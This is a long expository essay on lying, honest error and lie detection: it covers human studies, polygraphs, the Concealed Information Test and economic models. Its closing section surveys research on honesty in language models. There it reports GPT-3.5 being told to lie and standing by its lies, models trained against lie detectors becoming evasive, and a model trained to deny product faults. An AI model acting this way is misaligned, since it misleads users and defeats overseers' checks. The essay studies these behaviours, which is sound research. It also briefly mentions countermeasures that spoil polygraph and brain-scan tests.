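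But narrowing down a number with yes-or-no questions works well only if the speaker has one clear belief. Suppose his credence is 0.4 in number 700, 0.35 in number 200 and 0.25 in number 300. Asked whether the number is above 500, he sincerely says no, because he is 60% confident that it isn't. Asked whether it is above 250, he says no again, because he now has to choose between 200 and 300 and favours 200. The examiner therefore arrives at 200, although the speaker thinks 700 is the most likely number. A careful examiner would finish by asking whether he is more confident in 200 than in any other number.

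An imperfect detector is much less reliable over ten questions than over one. Suppose it catches 80% of lies, wrongly flags 10% of true answers, and makes independent errors. It would catch all ten lies of someone who lies every time in only about 11% of cases, and an honest person would have only a 35% chance of answering all ten questions without a false alarm. Asking each question nine times and following the majority of the readings would raise these chances to about 82% and 99%. That takes 90 questions, and it helps only if the errors are independent. Someone who stays calm while lying may go undetected all nine times.

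The speaker can also refuse to answer, which leaves a machine that compares statements with beliefs nothing to test. The formulas for a perfect detector cover only people who assert something. If the witness refuses every question, the listener is left with the 1,000 balls he started with.

Refusing only some questions hides less. Suppose the examiner numbers the balls from 0 to 999 and asks a yes-or-no question about each of the ten binary digits (ones and zeros) of the correct number. A witness who refuses one question leaves at most two balls that fit his other answers, and one who refuses three leaves at most eight. His reasons for refusing must also be unrelated to the answers. If he keeps silent exactly when the honest answer would be yes, anyone who notices the pattern can work out the number.

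Refusing to take the test is stronger evidence of guilt when fewer innocent people refuse. Suppose that 20 of 100 suspects are guilty and all of them refuse. If 10% of the innocent suspects also refuse, 71% of those who refuse are guilty. If half of the innocent suspects refuse, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, the figure is 33%.

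## Evidence about lies, mistakes and lie detection among people

The examples so far have used invented values of *m* and *h*. To measure the real ones, researchers would have to ask many people the same questions, find out privately what each person believes, see who then lies, and check every belief against the facts. The best-known studies of lying do only part of this, so the evidence on the asymmetry hypothesis is indirect. Most of them record whether a speaker believed what he said, not whether he was right. In *Deception detection research*, the philosopher Peter Graham reviews this work at length but discusses only speakers' sincerity, leaving their competence for later.

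One experiment he describes comes close to measuring both rates, but its result is trivial. Timothy Levine had students play a trivia game for money, each with a partner who secretly worked for him. When the experimenter left the room, the partner suggested looking in a folder for the answers. Another experimenter later asked the students whether they had cheated. Of the first 126 students, 96 hadn't cheated and said so, 12 had cheated and confessed, and 18 had cheated and denied it. All 108 honest answers were true and all 18 lies were false, so *m* and *h* were both 1. The students couldn't be mistaken about whether they had just looked in the folder. Any experiment that asks people about their own recent actions will get much the same result.

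### What everyday lies are about

How often liars have this kind of first-hand knowledge depends on what they lie about. DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, asked 77 college students and 70 people from the local community to keep a week-long diary of every lie they told and every social interaction lasting at least ten minutes. The students reported about two lies a day and the community members about one. Serota et al. (2010), in *Prevalence of Lying*, regard this as the best research on how often people lie, but point out that both samples were small.

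| What the lie was about | Students | Community members |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings and opinions | 37% | 30% |
| Actions, plans and whereabouts | 27% | 28% |
| Achievements and knowledge | 16% | 17% |
| Reasons for the liar's behaviour | 10% | 11% |
| Other facts, and possessions | 9% | 15% |

About nine in ten lies were about the liar. Even in the last row, liars often knew the truth, as did the participant who claimed that their father was an ambassador. An earlier example assumed that 80% of lies are about the liar's own affairs. If the first four rows count as the liar's own affairs, the share in the diaries was 85% to 91%. That would raise *m* in the example from 0.94 to about 0.96, though the example's accuracy rates are still guesses.

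A listener would learn less from some of the lies than that figure suggests. Someone who praises a friend's muffins but dislikes them knows his own opinion, and a lie detector would reveal it, but he may not know whether other people would enjoy them. One participant disagreed when someone praised her drawing, though she privately thought it was good, and she may have been wrong. Another told a friend that she and Ted still liked each other, when she didn't know whether Ted liked her. That isn't clearly a lie by the definition used here, because she had no firm belief that Ted had lost interest.

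DePaulo and her colleagues also told participants to count any deliberate attempt to mislead. Of the lies recorded, 9% of the students' and 23% of the community members' were "subtle", which includes evasions and literally true statements meant to deceive, like Mary's answer about Valentino. Most of the lies were trivial. Participants rated their seriousness at a little over 3 on a scale from 1 to 9 and said they would tell most of them again. People presumably tell more serious lies to hide things like affairs and thefts, which they also know about first-hand.

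The diaries therefore support a high *m*, but they contain no honest statements from which to estimate *h*.

### Perjury and mistaken identity

Both lies and honest mistakes can lead to wrongful convictions. The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities, collects cases in which courts or officials cleared someone after a conviction. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 147 exonerations from that year. Perjury or another false accusation contributed to 106 of them (72%), and mistaken identification by a witness contributed to 38 (26%). Both can occur in the same case, as they did in that of Kerry Max Cook, whom Texas twice sentenced to death for the same murder.

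By April 2026, the Registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025, according to excerpts from its next report quoted in The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026). In *April 29; National Registry*, the blog's publisher, Harold Levy (2026), quotes figures showing official misconduct in 70 of the 97 cases, including perjury by an official in 30.

The case of Sherman Townsend, one of the men cleared in 2025, is almost the reverse of Ronald Cotton's. After a home invasion in Minneapolis, a man from the neighbourhood told police he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house, and a court convicted Townsend in 1998. Later, in prison, the man told Townsend that he had committed the crime himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. He knew who had broken into the house when he accused Townsend, while Jennifer Thompson, who expressed the same certainty in court, didn't know who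 had attacked her.

Other perjurers know much less. An acquaintance of Gilbert Merritt testified that Merritt had confessed to a part in a murder in Norfolk, Virginia. The witness later recanted and said that a detective had coerced the testimony. A witness who invents a confession knows that he never heard one, but he may have no idea who committed the murder. His lie counts towards *m* because he is right about the confession. A jury that caught him lying would have learned that Merritt didn't confess to him, but Merritt could still have been guilty.

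The Registry's figures don't show that lies are more often false than honest testimony is, because the Registry only includes convictions that turned out to be wrong. It leaves out honest witnesses who correctly identified a criminal, as well as lies that juries didn't believe. Suppose that 1,000 witnesses each say whether a certain man is guilty, and that 900 are sincere and right 98% of the time. The other 100 lie, and their private beliefs are right only 60% of the time. The sincere witnesses make 18 false statements and the liars make 60. Lies then make up 77% of the false statements, even though *h* is 0.98 and *m* is 0.60.

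The balance between lies and mistakes in the Registry also depends on which crimes people reinvestigate. Fisher's *Texas Justice 22 Years on* reports figures from 2012 in which perjury or false accusation contributed to 51% of exonerations and mistaken identification to 43%. Sexual assaults then made up 35% of the cases, but in 2024 they made up 6% and homicides 58%. Pew Charitable Trusts' *registry finds more exonerations in 2012* (2013) reports that mistaken identification was the leading cause of wrongful convictions for sexual assault and robbery, while deliberate misidentification was the leading cause in homicide cases. The growing share of perjury may therefore reflect a change in which cases lawyers reopen rather than in how often witnesses lie.

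One liar can also account for many exonerations. Seventeen of the exonerations in 2024 resulted from misconduct by one former Houston narcotics officer, Gerald Goines. In Chicago, a police sergeant and his fellow officers planted drugs and weapons on people, which led to more than 200 exonerations. In 31 of the 97 cases from 2025, no crime had taken place, so no witness could have mistaken an innocent person for the culprit.

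### How well people spot lies

Jurors and detectives often believe they can see when a witness is lying. In a survey Graham describes, 64% of 4,840 people in 75 countries, asked how to tell when someone is lying, said that liars avert their gaze. Reviews have found that liars make about as much eye contact as honest people. A higher voice and wider pupils may be slightly connected with lying, but the connection is too weak to help judge one person's statement.

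In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. They were right about 54% of the time. Half of the statements in most such experiments are lies, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Police officers, detectives and court judges did no better than students. Accuracy was also almost the same whether or not the speakers had a special reason to want people to believe them.

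The judges correctly classified 61% of the honest statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Psychologists call this tendency the truth bias.

Levine argues in his truth-default theory that this bias is mostly sensible. He says people don't normally ask themselves whether a speaker is honest, but assume it until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a story that conflicts with what they already know. They are occasionally fooled, but they are usually right because most people are honest most of the time. Even a student in DePaulo's study who told two lies a day presumably made hundreds of honest statements.

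The theory also implies that a judge's accuracy depends on what share of the statements are honest. The table shows how often a judge with the average rates of 61% and 47% would classify a statement correctly, if those rates stayed the same as the share of honest statements changed.

| Share of statements that are honest | Average judge | Someone who believes everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
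| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 80% | 58% | 80% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |

When people judge a statement to be a lie, they are therefore more likely to be right in the standard experiment, where half the statements are lies, than in ordinary life. If 80% of statements are honest, 77% of the statements that the average judge takes for lies are honest. By the gain formula for an imperfect detector, a listener in the earlier example of 100 answers who reversed the answers he took for lies would be right only about 56% of the time, compared with 69% if he believed every answer.

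In Levine's cheating experiment, seven students who hadn't cheated agreed to record false confessions. Another 127 students watched a selection of the honest and dishonest interviews, with no other evidence to go on. They recognized 95% of the honest confessions but only 12% of the false ones. They were right about 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones, little better than guessing. Viewers seem to have believed nearly every confession because people rarely have a reason to admit to something they didn't do.

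If these viewers had judged all 126 original interviews at the same accuracy rates, they would have been right 59% of the time. Believing every student would have been right 86% of the time, but it would have caught none of the 18 liars, and catching liars may be all an investigator cares about.

Levine later found that some people seem honest, and others dishonest, whether or not they are lying. Confident, friendly people who give plausible explanations seem sincere, while those who fidget and hesitate seem insincere. Viewers were very accurate when he chose recordings in which these impressions matched the facts, and very inaccurate when he chose recordings in which they didn't. People who seem honest may also learn that they can get away with lying, and so lie more often. If so, a disproportionate share of the lies people hear in everyday life comes from the liars they are worst at catching.

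### When to trust what people say

These results are a problem for some philosophical accounts of why people are justified in believing what others tell them. Elizabeth Fricker holds that listeners should monitor a speaker for signs of insincerity, and that ordinary listeners can do this to some extent because most people aren't expert deceivers. Graham replies that the research rules out such an ability. A listener who believes a stranger because "she seemed perfectly normal" has little evidence about whether the stranger is lying.

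Fricker objects that people may detect lies better in normal life than in laboratories, where liars often have little to gain and no fear of discovery. Graham points out that researchers have also used recordings of real police interviews, in which the suspects had strong reasons to lie well, and viewers did no better. Levine's cheaters also had a motive, since they had taken money dishonestly in what they believed was a federally funded study. This evidence seems a good answer to the claim that high stakes make liars easy to detect, but it doesn't cover everything listeners can use outside the laboratory, such as what they know about the speaker's past.

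When people catch a lie, they usually rely on evidence other than the liar's behaviour. Researchers asked 202 American students how they had discovered a lie someone told them. About 32% had heard the truth from a third person, 18% had physical evidence, 14% got a confession and 31% used a combination of methods. Only 2% relied just on the liar's behaviour. A smaller study of police officers and members of the public in Spain had similar results, although when asked how lies can be detected in general, the same people mostly mentioned behaviour.

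True lies like Ibbieta's usually pass such checks, so any estimate of *m* based on lies that people have caught will make liars look better informed than they are.

Graham's main lesson is that listeners shouldn't base their trust on how a speaker looks or sounds. His examples suggest better reasons for trust, such as that the speaker has no motive to lie about the matter, or that the claim agrees with evidence the speaker couldn't have influenced. He also says that learning something from another person generally requires that person to be competent as well as sincere, and Thompson was sincere but mistaken.

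### The polygraph

Polygraph examiners hope that instruments will detect signs of lying that listeners miss. But every bodily reaction the machine records can also occur when people aren't lying, so examiners have to compare a suspect's reactions to different questions.

The comparison-question test, the standard method in criminal cases, mixes questions about the crime with questions about vaguer misdeeds. The examiner might ask the warehouse suspect, "Did you break into the warehouse on Friday night?" and "Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" He words the vaguer questions, called comparison questions, so that almost everyone will want to answer no but feel uneasy doing so. He asks the full list several times. If the suspect reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime, the examiner concludes that he is lying about it. If the suspect reacts more strongly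 to the comparison questions, he passes. If there is little difference, the result is inconclusive.

The reasoning depends on the assumption that innocent people will worry more about a petty theft in their past than about an accusation that could send them to prison. Some surely won't, and an honest man who is terrified that nobody will believe him may react most strongly when the examiner mentions the burglary. A guilty man who has read about the test can bite his tongue or do difficult sums during the comparison questions, so that his reactions to the other questions look smaller.

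A committee of the US National Research Council examined the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It found 57 studies good enough to use, though it thought most were low quality. It concluded that for people who haven't trained to beat the test, a polygraph examination about a specific event does much better than chance but is far from perfect. In the typical laboratory study, a randomly chosen liar would have a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen honest person about 86% of the time. The few studies of real cases gave a similar figure, but the committee warned that such results probably overstate how accurate polygraphs are in practice.

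The committee's best-known calculation is about screening employees for spies. Suppose that ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test is about as accurate as in the better studies. If the examiners set it to catch eight of the ten, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail, so only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If they set it to fail fewer people, only about 40 loyal employees fail, but eight of the spies pass. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

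The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar updated this review in 2019 and found no reason in later research to revise its conclusions. Real cases are hard to use because researchers need to know who was guilty, and they often rely on confessions. If a guilty burglar fails the test and the examiner then presses him until he confesses, researchers will count the test as correct. If he passes, the examiner lets him go, he doesn't confess, and the mistake is left out of the data. Studies that identify innocent people by somebody else's confession can also miss those who failed the test, since police are less likely to pursue another suspect after the first has failed. A test no better than chance could look very accurate in such a study.

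### Testing what a suspect knows

Examiners use the Concealed Information Test to look for signs that a suspect recognizes details of the crime that only the culprit and the investigators should know. They do not have to judge whether he is lying.

Suppose a burglar entered a warehouse through a skylight, and the police have kept this secret. The examiner asks the suspect how the burglar got in and reads out five answers: a side door, a skylight, a loading hatch, a basement window and an air vent. A sensor on the suspect's fingers measures how much he sweats after each one. An innocent person has no reason to react more to the skylight than to the other answers. But the culprit is likely to recognize it, and people tend to react to things that mean something to them. The examiner then repeats this with other details, such as what the burglar stole and which tool he left behind.

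If an innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most to the right answer on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance that he does so on all six questions is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. But requiring all six would miss many guilty people. A culprit who reacts most to the right answer 70% of the time would do so on all six questions in only about 12% of tests. If the examiner requires only four or more, he catches 74% of such culprits, and the chance of flagging an innocent person is still only 1.7%.

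These figures hold only if the details stay secret. If a newspaper has printed two of the six answers and an innocent suspect reacts to both, he needs only two more by chance to reach four, which raises his risk of failing from 1.7% to 18%. The wrong answers must also be as plausible as the right one, which the examiner can check by trying the questions on people who know nothing about the case.

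David Lykken introduced the test in a 1959 experiment with mock crimes. He correctly classified 44 of 50 examinations of guilty participants and all 48 examinations of innocent ones. In 2001, Vance MacLaren combined 22 later laboratory studies and found that the test identified 76% of people who had the hidden knowledge and cleared 83% of those who didn't. In 1990, Eitan Elaad examined records of real Israeli police cases and found that the test cleared 98% of innocent suspects but caught only 42% of guilty ones. In a later Israeli study that added a measure of breathing, the test caught 76% of the guilty and cleared 94% of the innocent.

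A real burglar may fail to react because he never noticed a detail or has forgotten it. A participant in a mock crime is much more likely to remember what he took, since the experimenter told him to take it. Investigators may also have few facts that the culprit would remember and nobody else has heard about. Police in Japan use the test routinely, but they have to collect suitable details before those details become public. The test also can't distinguish a burglar from a witness who watched him climb through the skylight, since both know how he got in.

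The suspect doesn't have to lie or even speak. As long as he sits still and pays attention, the examiner can see whether he reacts to the skylight, so refusing to answer doesn't protect him as it would from a lie detector. The test looks for knowledge directly, so it isn't a lie detector in the sense used here. But if he claims to know nothing about the burglary, a strong result is also evidence that he lied.

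But recognition can be mistaken. Thompson sincerely remembered Cotton as her attacker, so she would presumably have reacted strongly to his photograph among photographs of strangers. A Concealed Information Test about the burglary avoids this problem only because the police already know that the burglar used the skylight. Investigators sometimes use a version of the test to look for facts they don't have, such as where a suspect hid the stolen goods. A strong reaction to one location then shows at most where he believes the goods are, and he may not know that a partner has moved them.

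Researchers have also looked for lies and hidden knowledge in brain scans, which can show changes in blood flow as a person answers questions or recognizes something. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported in 2011 that they could identify every participant who was concealing knowledge of a date, as long as the participants cooperated. After participants learned to move a finger or toe slightly when certain irrelevant dates appeared, the researchers' accuracy fell to 33%.

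## How speakers would change once lies could be detected

Ganis's participants could spoil a brain scan just by moving a finger or a toe. People who couldn't spoil the reading would still have a reason to change what they say, or even what they believe. The earlier estimates of a detector's value ignored this by holding the share of sincere assertions (*s*) fixed, along with *h* and *m*, as if speakers didn't know about the detector.

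Liars may sometimes give up and tell the truth, as a listener would hope. Farnam Street's *The Lie Detector Paradox* quotes Vaughan Bell, who wrote in the *Guardian* that people are more truthful when wired up to a bogus lie detector. On yes-or-no questions, though, this wouldn't improve on what a perfect detector already achieves. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 20 of them lies, the listener is right 87% of the time with such a detector. The figure stays the same if every liar turns honest, because he learns no more from an honest "yes" than from a "no" he knows is a lie.

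With open questions, by contrast, nearly all of a lie detector's value could come from deterring lies rather than exposing them. When speakers had to name one of 1,000 balls, exposing the lies left the listener's accuracy at about 68%. If fear of exposure made the liars name the ball they believed was drawn, accuracy would rise to 87%.

### Deceiving without lying

A would-be liar may also refuse to answer. Suppose that 10 of the 20 liars in every 100 speakers do this when asked a yes-or-no question. If the refusals give the listener no clue to the right answer, and he tosses a coin for each one, he is right 82.5% of the time overall.

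Misleading truths, like Mary's remark about Valentino's illness, could do more damage, because the detector would pass them and a listener who has just seen a speaker pass may not think to ask anything else. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, found that people preferred evasion to a direct lie, especially when they could tell part of the truth. A detector would presumably strengthen that preference.

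One kind of truthful deception would stop working. In *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini study games in which players can deceive by telling the truth. For instance, a player who expects the listener to disbelieve him can mislead her with an accurate answer. If a detector showed her that he believed his own answer, she would trust it and not be misled.

People can also avoid learning what they would otherwise have to hide. A man selling a car that makes an odd noise can decide not to have the engine inspected, and then say sincerely that he knows of no fault. In one respect this is worse for the buyer than an ordinary lie, because a liar knows the truth and the right questions could reveal it, while here neither the seller nor the buyer knows it. The buyer's best option is to ask whether the seller suspects a fault and why he hasn't had the engine checked.

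A company whose engineers know that a heater catches fire can also send out a salesman whom nobody has told. It could even test candidates on its own lie detector and hire the ones who pass. The salesman's mistaken belief lowers *h*, but the engineers still know the truth, and a buyer who insists on testing them can find it out.

### Coming to believe it

A speaker who deceives himself can say something false without consciously lying. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved this ability because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes his own falsehood doesn't show the signs that might give away a conscious liar. He also avoids the mental effort of lying, and others may punish him less if they find out. People who deceive themselves about their own merits can display more confidence than they should, which also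 has social advantages. Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because the mind keeps some processes apart, such as conscious and unconscious memories.

Some evidence fits the theory. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. In an experiment from *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, participants led to deceive themselves reported less mental effort than those who deceived knowingly.

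But overconfidence may just be a mistake. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, admires the theory but thinks psychologists apply it too freely. He says self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one distorted, and the part of the mind that has the accurate one must control what the other part sees. An inaccurate thermostat isn't deceiving itself, because it has no accurate reading to hide. Similarly, the fact that observers overrate a confident person doesn't show that part of his mind knows the truth.

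Pinker also rejects the popular idea that people delude themselves to stay motivated. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying, but a man only tries things he thinks have at least an even chance. He could come to believe his chance is 70%, but it would be better to lower his bar to 30% and keep the accurate estimate, since he may need it for other decisions. Pinker therefore thinks self-deception makes evolutionary sense only when others are trying to detect deceit.

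Other critics doubt the theory even then. Fridland (2011), in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, argues that giving self-deception this purpose undermines the idea that it is easy and common. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, object that von Hippel and Trivers overlook how bad people feel about deceiving and whether anyone believes self-deceptive talk. They point out that observers often notice that self-deceivers don't really believe what they say.

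Research on human lie detection also poses a problem for the theory. If people distinguish lies from honest statements only 54% of the time, conscious liars hardly need help avoiding detection. A defender could answer that our ancestors judged neighbours they had known for years, not strangers on a recording. A reliable machine would create the pressure that the theory describes, whether or not human judges ever did.

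Suppose lie detection makes half of the 20 liars in the example sincerely believe the lies they used to tell. The other ten go on lying, and the listener reverses their answers and is right about 9.5 of them on average. The ten who now believe their lies pass the test, so the listener accepts their answers. Those answers are true only if the speaker's old belief was wrong, which happens 5% of the time, so he is right about 0.5 of them on average. With the 68 correct answers from the 80 people who were honest all along, the total is 78 out of 100.

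| Former liars who now believe their lie | *s* | *h* | *m* | Listener's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 78% |
| All | 1 | 0.69 | no lies left | 69% |

Half of the detector's 18-point gain disappears, but the listener's accuracy is still higher than the 69% he had without it. Even if every liar came to believe his lie, his accuracy would fall back to 69% but no lower. He could still be harmed by trusting the detector too much if he assumes that statements that pass are still true 85% of the time, because the figure has dropped to 76%.

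The conversions also widen the gap between *m* and *h* from 10 points to 19, although nobody has learned anything. A working lie detector could thus make the asymmetry hypothesis truer simply by increasing the share of honest speakers who have convinced themselves of what they say.

How many liars could come to believe their own lies surely depends on the subject. People already tend to believe what they wish were true, as the planners of the fishing trips did, and a salesman might persuade himself that his product is excellent. The warehouse burglar would find it much harder to believe that he spent Friday night at his sister's.

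Whether a machine could detect self-deception also depends on which of Pinker's two kinds it is. If the speaker still has an accurate representation, a good enough machine might find it, as it might find the conviction behind the hiring decisions of Pepp's professor. A speaker who is merely biased has no accurate representation for the machine to find.

### What economic models predict

Economists have modeled how people might change what they say without changing what they believe. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, use the example of politicians who always want war and voters who want it only when it is good for them. The politicians know which wars would be good for voters. Before any case comes up, they commit to a policy on how often to lie, and the voters know that policy. A lie is a message that differs from the facts. The detector flags each lie with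 a fixed probability and never flags a true statement. The voters see the message and any flag, then decide. The politicians face no penalty for getting caught beyond its effect on that decision.

Suppose 200 of 600 possible wars are good, and voters support a war if the chance that it is good is at least one half. Without a detector, the politicians do best by calling all 200 good wars good and lying about 200 of the 400 bad ones. The claim "this war is good" is then true half the time, just often enough for voters to support all 400 wars described that way. They decide correctly in 400 cases, the same number as if they had ignored the politicians and rejected every war.

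If a detector caught 20% of lies and the politicians didn't change their policy, unflagged claims that a war is good would be true 56% of the time. That is more than the voters need, so the politicians would lie about 250 bad wars instead of 200. The detector would catch 50 of these lies, but 200 would still get through, so the voters would gain nothing.

| Chance of catching a lie | Lies | Lies caught | Wars | Correct decisions |
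|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 300 | 500 |

At a detection rate of 50%, the politicians are lying about every bad war, so they can't offset a better detector by lying more often. If *μ* is the share of good wars and *t* is the probability that voters require, politicians reach this limit at a detection rate of 1 − *μ*(1 − *t*)/[*t*(1 − *μ*)].

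Beyond that point, the politicians start to lie about good wars too. A caught lie of this kind doesn't stop the war, because it proves that the war is good. With an 80% detector, the politicians call 125 good wars bad, and the detector catches 100 of these lies. They also truthfully call 25 bad wars bad. That leaves 50 unflagged warnings, half of them about good wars, so the voters go to war even after hearing one. The voters finally benefit, though, because the detector now exposes 300 of the 375 lies told in favour of bad wars.

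This depends heavily on the politicians sticking to their policy. When Min and Ederer let them sometimes abandon it, a better detector can hurt the voters. If the policy binds in only a third of cases, a detector helps the voters when it catches fewer than a quarter of lies or more than half, but not in between. In a version where the politicians always stick to their policy and the world has more than two possible states, the detector makes no difference to anyone's payoff, however good it is. With more than two states, as with the 1,000 balls, exposing a lie no longer reveals the truth.

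If speakers can't commit in advance to what they will say, and instead say whatever suits them at the time, detection can reduce lying. Min and Ederer attribute this result to a 2018 model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, which also defines a lie as a message that differs from the facts. For example, if the owner of a middling used car claims that it is perfect and gets caught, the buyer may assume that it is a wreck. The owner may therefore do better to admit that it is middling, while the owner of a real wreck has nothing to lose by lying. Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences* (2019) shows that when the two sides share some interests, even a detector that catches fewer than half of lies can make it possible for the speaker to reveal everything. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) found that training a language model against a lie detector can make the model either honest or evasive.

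A questioner who has no machine can check stories instead. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, model a suspect who knows whether he is guilty and a judge who can, with some effort, check what he says. A precise story is more convincing than a vague one but easier to disprove, and if the judge disproves it and convicts him, she adds a penalty. If checking is enough of a threat, innocent suspects are always precise and guilty ones only sometimes are. The judge convicts anyone who is vague and checks some of the precise stories. In this case, more accurate checks make guilty suspects lie less often, but a harsher penalty doesn't, because the judge responds by checking less. If a confession earns a lighter sentence, guilty suspects who would have been vague confess instead.

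Speakers can also remain vague when nobody punishes them for it. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, analyse a speaker who wants the listener to believe the facts are favourable and a listener who must pay to inspect a claim. Speakers with the most favourable facts are precise and truthful, those with the least favourable facts imitate them, and those in between make vague claims that the listener never inspects.

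All these models assume that the speaker knows the truth, so every lie is false and every sincere statement is true. Both *m* and *h* are therefore 1 by assumption, and a lie detector gives the same results as a fact-checker, so the models can't test the asymmetry hypothesis. A judge who relied on the model of the suspect would also treat Ronald Cotton's muddled alibi as proof of guilt, because no innocent person in that model ever gets his own story wrong.

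### Hopes and fears about a world of detectors

In an essay for Edge, the writer Sam Harris calls deception perhaps the principal enemy of human cooperation, more so even than violence, and blames lies for sustaining everything from infidelity to genocide. He hopes for detectors hidden behind the panelling of courtrooms and boardrooms, so that people would assume a machine was checking every important conversation.

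In *A World Without Lies*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that hidden lie detectors will arrive soon. But he thinks that even a cheap, conspicuous lie-detecting cap would change a great deal, because anyone who refused to wear it would be admitting that he expected to lie. One commenter answers that people who object to the technology could all refuse it, making each refusal less incriminating. Another worries that a cap might record anxiety or surprise even when the wearer was silent.

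Hanson mainly doubts the idea of lying itself, because he thinks many people can easily get into a state of mind in which they "honestly" say whatever suits them, whatever else they believe. Cheap detectors would reward that talent and encourage others to practise it. Someone might then invent a detector for self-deception, and Hanson expects a murky arms race. The adaptation example only partly supports his worry, because self-deception in it can cancel the detector's benefit but can't make the listener less accurate than he was before.

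Friedman sees the same opportunity for people who are good at believing what they want to believe, politicians above all, but he also expects economic gains. Companies could buy from outsiders with less fear of fraud, and their own managers and workers would find it harder to mislead each other. He can't tell whether companies would grow or shrink as a result, though society should be richer. Governments might grow because taxes would be harder to evade, or shrink because politicians would find it harder to lie to the public.

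Friedman's darkest prediction is that lie detectors could make torture more useful to interrogators. A prisoner may say anything to make torture stop, but interrogators with a lie detector could tell when he was saying what he believed. The public might also object less, since the authorities could argue that an innocent suspect only has to say that he is innocent. His novel *Salamander* includes this use of truth-telling magic.

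He suggests looking for evidence in societies where people believed that a false oath would kill them. The Comanche believed this about oaths taken in a particular form. In seventeenth-century England, one argument against hearsay in court was that the person quoted hadn't been under oath. Studying such societies could show how far the fear of exposure changes what people say, but not how listeners would respond to a detector's readings, because an oath gives them none.

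## Separating honesty from accuracy in tests of language models

Studying *m* and *h* among people is hard partly because a suspect's first answer to a question may influence his second. With a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, researchers can start each conversation from scratch, so they can ask a question when the model has no reason to deceive anyone, ask it again when there is a strong reason, and compare the answers. But the comparison reveals lying only if the first answer shows what the model believes, and it isn't obvious that a program believes anything.

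### What counts as a belief

One way around this problem is an operational definition, which defines a word by how it is measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris in a quiz and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller in the south of France asks the way to the capital.

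Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people still dispute whether models believe things in the human sense. In favour of the idea, they cite research suggesting that models use a stored fact in many contexts, and that a model trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally. In their own tests, larger models passed the consistency checks more often. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that models have beliefs or intentions. He thinks training rewards models for pleasing people whether or not their answers are right, which makes their output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

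We can test models without resolving this disagreement. If a model describes a car's engine accurately to a mechanic but inaccurately to a buyer, the buyer is misinformed, whatever we call the accurate description.

A more practical worry is that the neutral answer is also a statement, and may itself be dishonest. Suppose a company trains a model to deny that the company's heaters catch fire. The model will deny it under neutral questioning too, and researchers will record the denial as its belief. Related questions may expose a contradiction, but only if the company's training didn't cover them. The professor in Pepp's example presents a similar difficulty, because her hiring decisions and her considered judgement point to different beliefs.

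### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) had already distinguished honesty from accuracy in AI by defining three properties. A system is truthful if what it states is true, honest if it believes what it states, and undeluded if what it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. In these terms, *h* measures how undeluded a system is about what it asserts sincerely, and *m* measures how undeluded it is about what it lies about.

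Evans and colleagues found it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to models of that time, such as GPT-3. For later systems, they suggested ascribing beliefs that predict what the system does when it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Four years later, Ren and colleagues adopted a definition based only on a model's answers, so it doesn't test whether beliefs correspond naturally to those computations.

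*Truthful AI* recommends that standards for AI require truthfulness rather than honesty alone, mainly because enforcing honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and a developer could prevent this by building a system too obscure to interpret. An AI system with many parts might also resemble a company whose spokeswoman sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. And if training rewards a system both for honesty and for a convenient falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood, as some liars in the earlier example came to believe their own lies.

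Evans and colleagues therefore proposed a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. They also defined an AI lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for its truth. All lies are false under that definition, but the system need not have had the right answer.

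In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model knew the right one. They collected more than 20,000 questions and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly when asked plainly. When they told GPT-3.5 to lie about the capital of France, for instance, it answered New York City. They also invented facts about fictional characters and supplied them in the prompt, so that the model would know the answer. When they asked follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 stood by its lies more than 80% of the time.

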